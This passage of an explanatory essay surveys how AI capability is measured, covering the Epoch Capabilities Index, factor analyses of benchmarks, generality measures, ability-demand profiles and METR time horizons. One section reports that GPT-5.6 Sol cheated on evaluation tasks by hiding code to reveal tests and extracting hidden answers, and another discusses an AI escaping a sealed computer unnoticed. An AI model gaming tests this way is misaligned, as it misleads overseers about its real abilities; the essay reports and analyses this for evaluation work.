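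This is good evidence that the general factor reflects more than release dates. A model that is better at mathematics than expected for its release date tends to be better at coding too. But adjusting for release date doesn't remove differences in size and training budget, which can be enormous even among models released in the same month, and a large model will usually beat a small one at everything.

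### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in scores that the general factor doesn't explain. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and fills in missing scores with estimates from similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, ranging from 0.19 to 0.30.

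The second component was much smaller, and barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of long computer tasks, such as operating a desktop or doing office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The analyst couldn't name this pattern until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

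The second component is uncorrelated with the first, so it shows a model's pattern of strengths, whatever its overall level. GPT-5's low score on this component means that it was better at mathematics and vision, relative to computer tasks, than the Claude models were. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 was bad at computer tasks.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all, as with the cars. Both worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores. The analyst takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer tasks and its models were not exceptional at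 advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data seems to him stronger evidence, although such training could also improve performance on other tasks.

The correlations show that one number is a fair summary of the models people have built so far, but they explain very little about why.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers often stop reporting a benchmark once it becomes too easy, so old and new models may have no tests in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares them using other models that were tested on both old and new benchmarks. Psychologists use similar methods to score exams in which candidates answer different questions.

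Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which is high when a small gain in capability makes a big difference to the score. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))).

This is an S-shaped curve. A model scores close to zero if it is far below the benchmark's difficulty, 50 per cent if it is exactly at that difficulty, and close to 100 per cent if it is far above it.

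A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions are as close as possible to the real scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Many sets of values would fit these scores equally well, because adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

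GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)), or 83 per cent. The table compares GPT-4 with GPT-5 and adds a harder, made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

| Model | Capability | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Predicted score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

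The same gap in capability produces a difference of 10 points on WinoGrande and 62 on the other test. If we looked only at WinoGrande, we might think that little had changed between the two models.

The formula fits the data fairly well, accounting for an average of 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. But the curves were fitted to these same scores, so this is an easier test than predicting new ones. The largest errors also follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies aim for different strengths, which is consistent with the Claudiness result.

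Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On the original scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, GPT-5 scored 2.65, and GPT-4 scored 1.60. Rescaling these scores in the same way puts GPT-4 at 125. The published index, which uses more data, puts it at 125.8.

The next table shows scores for some of the models that led the index. The values come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and the organisation's later updates, and they can shift slightly when new results come in.

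| Model | Released | ECI | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

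Neighbouring models in the table can be hard to rank. The ranges for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 overlap, so the 2.5-point difference is weak evidence that o3 was better. We can be much more confident in the difference between o1 and o3, whose ranges don't overlap.

The ranges also leave out some sources of error. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would make those models' index scores too high. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the real gap between these models and the leading closed ones is larger than the gap in their scores.

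Conversely, a specialised model may get a low overall score despite being excellent in its own field. The organisation therefore also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as we would expect of a model that scores 160 overall.

### Is the general factor getting weaker?

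Krakauer argues that a single number described AI models better in the past than it does now. He divides the models by release date and calculates the first component separately for each period. On his five main benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 per cent among those released between April and September 2024. In his account, developers all took the same approach in the first period, building bigger models and using more data, and then began to specialise.

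For models released after September 2024, his figure is 64 per cent on four benchmarks. This would be a large fall, but it comes from only four models, and he says he can't confirm a second factor. We can learn little from such a figure, because his own check on random data found that, with eight models and four benchmarks, randomly shuffling the scores produces a first component of 61 per cent or more about one time in twenty.

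The drop from 92 to 77 per cent has slightly better support, but there are only seven models in each period. He says it can't come from general progress over time, because six months is too short for much progress. But his first period lasted 13 months, and competition mathematics scores were rising by about 34 points a year. That period also included both GPT-4 and the much weaker Llama 2. Scores on different tests agree more when the models in a group differ more in overall strength, so the general factor could look weaker in the second period just because the models were closer together.

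He finds further signs of specialisation by removing the general factor and correlating what is left. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are then negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models trade off one area against another, for example coding against knowledge.

The arithmetic would produce this result anyway. His five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so once we remove it, each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero. A model that is above zero on some benchmarks must be below zero on others. If the remaining scores vary equally on all five benchmarks, their average correlation must be −0.25, which is almost exactly what he found. The positive correlations that remain, between competition mathematics and graduate science and between school arithmetic and coding, are more informative. They suggest some real groups of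 abilities, but not that improving one ability makes a model worse at another.

The general factor may well have weakened as developers specialised, and the Claudiness result makes this plausible. Showing it would require testing many more models from the same few months on the same benchmarks.

### How many dimensions?

Ilić and Gignac tested for a general factor in a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Krakauer reports that they found a dominant factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation. They prefer to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because they think it mostly reflects acquired knowledge and they found little evidence that the models could solve new problems.

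The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. One common rule keeps any component that accounts for more variation than a single test would. Another keeps only components larger than we would expect from shuffled data. In Krakauer's set of nine models and six benchmarks, the second component accounts for as much variation as 1.49 tests, so the first rule keeps it. Shuffled data reaches 1.92 one time in twenty, so the second rule rejects it. The same scores therefore have two factors under the first rule and one under the second. The second rule is safer with so few models, but its result doesn't show that a second factor is absent.

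One dimension isn't enough to compare people with AI models. Most adults can solve the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but they do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many AI models have shown the opposite pattern. In the ECI formula, a higher capability means a higher predicted score on every benchmark, so the formula can't predict that a person will do better on the puzzles and a model will do better on the science questions.

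A 2026 version of the index deals with this by rating each person or model on four abilities, which roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-and-answer tests. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The leading models score above every human group in scientific knowledge but below human experts on abstract puzzles.

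The analysis is good evidence that one axis can't describe both people and machines, but weak evidence that the right number is four. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores are available, and at first the computer found different axes on different runs. The runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new model in a series will probably improve on the last. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently.

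### What the gaps mean

According to Epoch AI, the ECI scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this. It compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because test makers chose to space the scores that way. In the ECI, the S-shaped curve sets the spacing. On a test with a slope of 1, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit of capability, and one from 50 to 88 per cent counts as two. Other curves can fit the scores just as well but would space the models differently.

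We can see the problem without even changing a prediction. Suppose we replace every capability C with a "strength" S = e^C, and every difficulty D with d = e^D. The formula for the score becomes

S^α / (S^α + d^α),

which gives exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. But the gaps are now very different.

| Model | Capability | Gain | Strength | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | | 4.95 | |
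| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 0.49 | 8.08 | 3.13 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.56 | 14.15 | 6.07 |

The two steps are nearly equal on the first scale, but the later step is almost twice as large on the second. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year, which looks like steady progress. Measured by strength, the same models improve by about 73 per cent a year, which is exponential growth. We can't use benchmark scores to decide which description is right, because both predict the same scores.

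The essay's author accepts that the order of the models mostly holds up. Replacing each model's index with its rank changes little, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97. But ranks would be a poor measure of progress, because the same improvement could raise the top rank by one if a company released it as a single upgrade, or by a hundred if the company released it in a hundred small steps.

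Epoch AI reports that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this kind of reasoning have improved by 6 points a year. Smoothly stretching the scale can turn a straight trend line into a curve, but it can't produce or remove a sudden bend. So if progress did suddenly speed up in 2024, either the models or the tests must have changed.

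*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the tests changed. Many of the benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. Their slopes are also about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older benchmarks. The ECI method can separate improvements in models from changes in the tests only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which nobody has established. Without this assumption, we can rank the models but can't measure how far apart they are.

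The essay calls this explanation far from conclusive. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in 2024 in a separate measure based on how long tasks take people, but the essay argues that a change in the mix of tasks could have caused that acceleration too. Neither side has ruled out the other's explanation. Running the older models on the newer tests, and the newer models on the older ones, would help decide between the explanations.

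The gaps are useful in practice if we convert them back into scores on particular tests. This gives definite predictions that we can check, such as that GPT-5 will beat GPT-4 by 10 points on WinoGrande. The order of two models is fairly reliable when their ranges of uncertainty are far apart and neither is a specialist, as with GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. It is much less reliable for two leading models released within a few months of each other, because a different mix of benchmarks could reverse it. The index, like a utility function, has an arbitrary zero, so dividing 167 by 125.8 does not show that GPT-6 Astra is a third more capable than GPT-4.

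## Does a measure of general power predict what a system can do outside its tests?

A model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index lets us predict how it will do on the benchmarks used to build the index. But people who buy AI systems, or worry about them, mostly care about tasks that no benchmark covers. A system's reach is the range of tasks it can do, including untested ones.

The tiger that loses to a man with poisoned meat shows why reach matters. Yudkowsky compares it with an asteroid on course for the Earth, which we could deflect with a can of black paint if we had enough warning. Unlike the asteroid, the tiger changes course whenever the man does, but it can no more counter the poison than the asteroid can counter the paint.

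He concludes that a very small push can decide a contest if the opponent can't model the domain it comes from. Choosing between the two positions of a switch takes only one bit, but that is enough if the opponent can't flip the switch back. Deep Blue examined hundreds of millions of chess moves a second, but this search would not have helped it against a kick, because it could model only chess.

A score in one domain is therefore a poor guide to danger, whether the score is high or low. Deep Blue played brilliant chess but threatened nobody. A person would fail any test of unarmed combat with tigers, and a tester relying on that test would wrongly conclude that people are no danger to tigers. To judge how dangerous an AI system is, we need to know what else it could do when it is losing at the task we tested, and whether the people overseeing it would notice in time to stop it.

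The argument also depends on access and resources. Yudkowsky grants that a man thrown naked into the tiger's pit with no time to prepare would be in trouble. The man needs meat, poison and a way to deliver them, and Kasparov needed to be in the same room as the computer. Even a suitcase bomb needs a few kilograms of material, and when two equally intelligent opponents compete, the richer one usually wins. The same AI model could be harmless on a sealed computer and dangerous with an internet connection and a bank account. But whoever seals the computer has to think of every way the AI could get out, and the tiger example gives reason to doubt that they will.

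A surprise may also work only once. A tiger that survives the poison might refuse that kind of meat in future. An opponent that can't model a tactic at first can often learn to, so how long the advantage lasts depends on how fast the opponent learns.

None of this gives us a way to measure reach. We can't test a system on every task, so its results need to follow a pattern that continues beyond the tests.

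### Capability and generality

In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo, one of the designers of the C-test, and four colleagues proposed separately measuring two things that people usually combine under "general intelligence": capability and generality. Both are calculated from a curve showing the share of tasks a system solves at each level of difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve. Generality is how close the curve comes to a single sharp drop, with the system solving every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it.

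Suppose two systems each attempt ten tasks at each of five levels.

| | Steady system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 10 | 5 |
| Level 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Level 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Level 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 0 | 7 |
| **Total solved** | **30** | **30** |
| **Capability** | **3** | **3** |
| **Generality** | **0.93** | **0** |

If each level covers one unit of difficulty, both systems have a capability of 3. A system with a perfect cliff at 3 would solve tasks with an average difficulty of 1.5, exactly half its capability. The further the real average is above that, the more the successes are spread out. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues define the spread S by

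S² = capability × (2 × average difficulty of solved tasks − capability).

The solved tasks have an average difficulty of 1.57 for the steady system and 2.5 for the erratic one, so S² is 0.4 and 6. They then rescale the result so that a perfect cliff scores 1, a system whose results have nothing to do with difficulty scores 0, and one that solves only the hardest tasks scores −1. If the difficulty scale runs from 0 to q, this is

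generality = 1 − S² / [capability × (q − capability)].

Generality makes it easier to predict whether a system will solve a new task when we know how difficult the task is. If we always guess the more likely outcome at that difficulty, we will be right 92 per cent of the time about the steady system and 64 per cent of the time about the erratic one. If we knew only that each system solves 60 per cent of tasks, we would always guess success and be right 60 per cent of the time about both.

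This measure also avoids an odd result of Dhar and colleagues' formula, which rated a system that solved everything up to difficulty 2 as far more general than one that solved everything up to difficulty 10. Each system solves everything up to its limit and nothing beyond it, so on this measure both get the top score for generality and differ only in capability.

Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues applied the measure to the C-test's letter sequences, using results from 48 people and 12 computer systems. Two simple programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. They solved some hard sequences that contained such a progression and failed easy ones that followed another rule. Someone who saw only the programs' total scores could easily have overestimated how well they would do on a different kind of sequence.

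People can be inconsistent too. Among 496 people who solved mazes, average generality was 0.31, and about 13 per cent did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones.

The measure's weak point is its difficulty scale. In another experiment, ten rats had to tell new smells from ones they had already met, with up to 72 smells to remember. Their success depended little on the number of smells, so their generality score was low. The rats may have been erratic, or the number of smells may not be what makes this task hard for a rat, and we can't determine which from the score.

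Language models raise the same problem. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that a model may solve very hard university mathematics and still get some basic arithmetic wrong. Such a model looks erratic if we rank problems by how hard people find them, but it may be more predictable on other scales.

### Eighteen scales of difficulty

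Zhou and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, use 18 scales instead of one. Their study, published in *Nature* in April 2026 after a 2025 preprint, is the strongest direct test so far of whether an ability profile predicts success on unseen tasks. The details and figures below come from the preprint.

Eleven of the scales describe kinds of thinking, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five describe areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Both can make a task harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, but they require no more mathematics.

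Each scale runs from 0 to 5, and level 5 also includes anything harder. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with numbers.

They took 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate every question on every scale. That made 289,944 ratings, more than people could have produced. Five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. Their agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

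The ratings show that some benchmarks don't test what their names suggest. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales. A model could fail it for reasons unrelated to logic, so its score is a poor basis for predicting how the model will reason elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale using only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand on that scale. They calculate the share of questions the model answers correctly at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50 per cent. They used about 3,800 questions to measure the natural science knowledge of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, and its ability was 4.3. It should answer about half the questions at that level, most of those at level 2, and fewer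 than half at level 5.

This figure depends much less on the choice of questions than an ordinary score does. Llama answered 62 per cent of those questions correctly. If we repeated the 699 hardest 500 times, its score would fall below 40 per cent, but its ability would still be 4.3. The figure also comes only from the model's own results, while a model's place on the Epoch index can shift when other models are added.

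Doing this for all 18 scales gives an ability profile, which we can compare with the demands of a new task. Suppose there were four scales, and a system had abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2. We would expect it to fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task needs twice the ability the system has on the second scale. Its strength on the third scale doesn't make up for this, and an average of the four abilities would hide the shortfall.

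### How well the profiles predict

For the main test, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor is a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees. It takes a question's 18 ratings, plus a number for how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly.

They compared it with two other predictors. One was a random forest whose input was a numerical summary of the words in the question. The other was a small Llama model that they had trained to predict the result from the question's text.

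The table shows how often each predictor gives a higher chance of success on a question the model got right than on one it got wrong, when we pick one of each at random. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings | Word summary | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
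| The whole task | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On new questions from familiar tasks, the demand ratings do no better than the trained Llama. But training the Llama predictor took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while training the one that uses the ratings took four seconds on an ordinary processor. On questions from an unfamiliar benchmark, the ratings do better than the trained Llama, and the word summary does slightly worse than guessing. The ratings' predicted chances of success are also more accurate there, missing the real rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for the trained Llama.

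A single overall score can't predict which questions a model will get right. If all we know is that a model gets 70 per cent of questions right, we have to give every question the same 70 per cent chance, which scores 0.5. But Zhou and colleagues report that six well-chosen scales predict about as well as all 18.

The results for individual models are less encouraging than the averages. The study covered 15 models:

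- six from OpenAI, from the old Babbage-002 and Davinci-002 to GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1
- five of Meta's Llama 3 models
- four small models that learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

On unfamiliar benchmarks, the demand ratings beat the trained Llama by an average of 0.08 for the nine models that don't reason at length before answering. For the six that do, the average lead is only 0.02. For o1, the most accurate model in the study, the two predictors score almost the same, at 0.710 and 0.704.

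Zhou and colleagues think the main reason is a shortage of very hard questions. The best models still answer many level 5 questions correctly, which leaves too few failures to learn from. This explanation is plausible, and harder questions would be a good way to test it. Until someone runs that test, the method has the least support for the kind of model that now leads the field. GPT-6 Astra scores about 24 points above o1 on the Epoch index and would presumably answer most of these questions correctly.

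The method also covers only text, leaving out images, robots and navigation, and it has few tasks in which a system must act and respond to what happens next. Only about 300 questions really test the understanding of other minds. The "new" benchmarks were not very new, since each was one of the original 20, held out from the predictor. All of them consist of questions that somebody can mark, so accurate predictions on them don't show that the profile would predict whether a model can run a project for a month.

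A tester must also be able to describe a task before rating its demands. A company can describe the paperwork it wants a model to handle, but the tiger had no reason to expect poisoned meat, so this method would not have helped it.

### Human time as the only scale

One of the 18 scales rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs for a task. The best-known forecast of AI progress, from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, uses human time as its only scale. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which we should expect it to succeed half the time.

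METR first estimates how long each task takes people. For most tasks it pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to try them, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The model then has an 80 per cent chance on a 30-minute task, 50 per cent on a two-hour task and 20 per cent on an eight-hour task.

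The horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

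So for most of these tasks, some feature other than length decided the result, not luck. A profile with several scales might have picked up that feature. The horizon gives a reasonable estimate of how many tasks of a given length a model will finish, but it predicts poorly which ones.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

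The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about these times. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by about as much as one person differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the time the horizon takes to double never changed by more than 10 per cent. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, so we can trust the trend more than any particular value. ErnestScribbler notes that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which could change the trend.

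### Other domains and the 16-hour limit

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but from different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A horizon three orders of magnitude shorter than 10 hours would be 36 seconds. Even similar sets of tasks can produce different horizons. In early 2026, horizons based on WeirdML, a collection of unusual machine-learning problems, were almost four times as long as METR's, though they doubled at a similar rate.

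The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because each is self-contained and a program can check the result. A two-hour task is one that a newcomer could do in two hours, though somebody who knows the project might need much less. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

METR has warned since May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, a tester needs enough tasks that the model fails. Suppose β is 1 and a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks. If it solves eight, the formula gives a horizon of 64 hours. If it solves nine, the horizon is 144 hours. One more success more than doubles the result, and both horizons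 are far longer than any task the model attempted.

Little evidence supports the top of the scale. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the others rely on estimates.

### What cheating did to one score

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests its work would have to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

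The horizon depends heavily on how the tester scores these attempts. The last column of the table uses the formula above with an invented β of 1.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Chance on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 22% |
| Ignore those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 64% |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | | over 87% |

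The normal rule counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Ignoring the cheating attempts leaves no results for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from the long-term trend and from other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

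Yudkowsky wanted a measure to give credit for creative shortcuts, and Sol's shortcuts are a real example. A customer who wants working software should count them as failures, because a program that passes the tests by copying the answers may be useless for anything else. Even for this customer, 11.3 hours could be too low, since Sol might have been able to do some of those tasks without shortcuts.

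Someone assessing danger has more reason to care about the shortcuts. Sol turned a contest about writing software into one about breaking the test, using a loophole the test's designers had left. This is a very small version of what the man did to the tiger. But 270 hours isn't a good measure of that ability either, because it reflects how long people would take to do the work Sol avoided. A skilled person might find the loophole in an afternoon. It would make more sense to treat finding loopholes as a separate domain and measure how long people take to do it.

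METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours may come from the test rather than from Sol.

### Longer and less tidy tasks

METR has since tried to extend the range of ability its tests can measure. On 20 November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which evaluates public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

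In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result would be more informative if we knew how many human designs the same researchers would have considered useful. Still, the older tasks could not provide this kind of evidence, because no program can check whether an idea for a test is good.

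Newsroom America also gives a likely reason for the gap. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for correct results. This works well when a computer can check the answer immediately. It is much harder to use for skills like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was right. If this explanation is correct, the horizon for checkable tasks could keep doubling while other abilities improve slowly, and a forecast based on coding would overstate what models can do on other tasks.

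In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI to argue that this is already happening. He says the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the METR trend predict. It also fell behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. He blames benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them.

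His evidence bears on the question more directly than another benchmark would, because it comes from work people wanted done. But it covers only a few months, and the mix of tasks can change as staff learn what to hand over. If they give better models harder work, the success rate could stay flat even as the models improve. His criticism applies more to people who extend the curve to other kinds of work than to the measurements, because METR already warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. A company that wants to know how a model will do on its own projects should try it on a sample of them and have people who know those projects judge the results.
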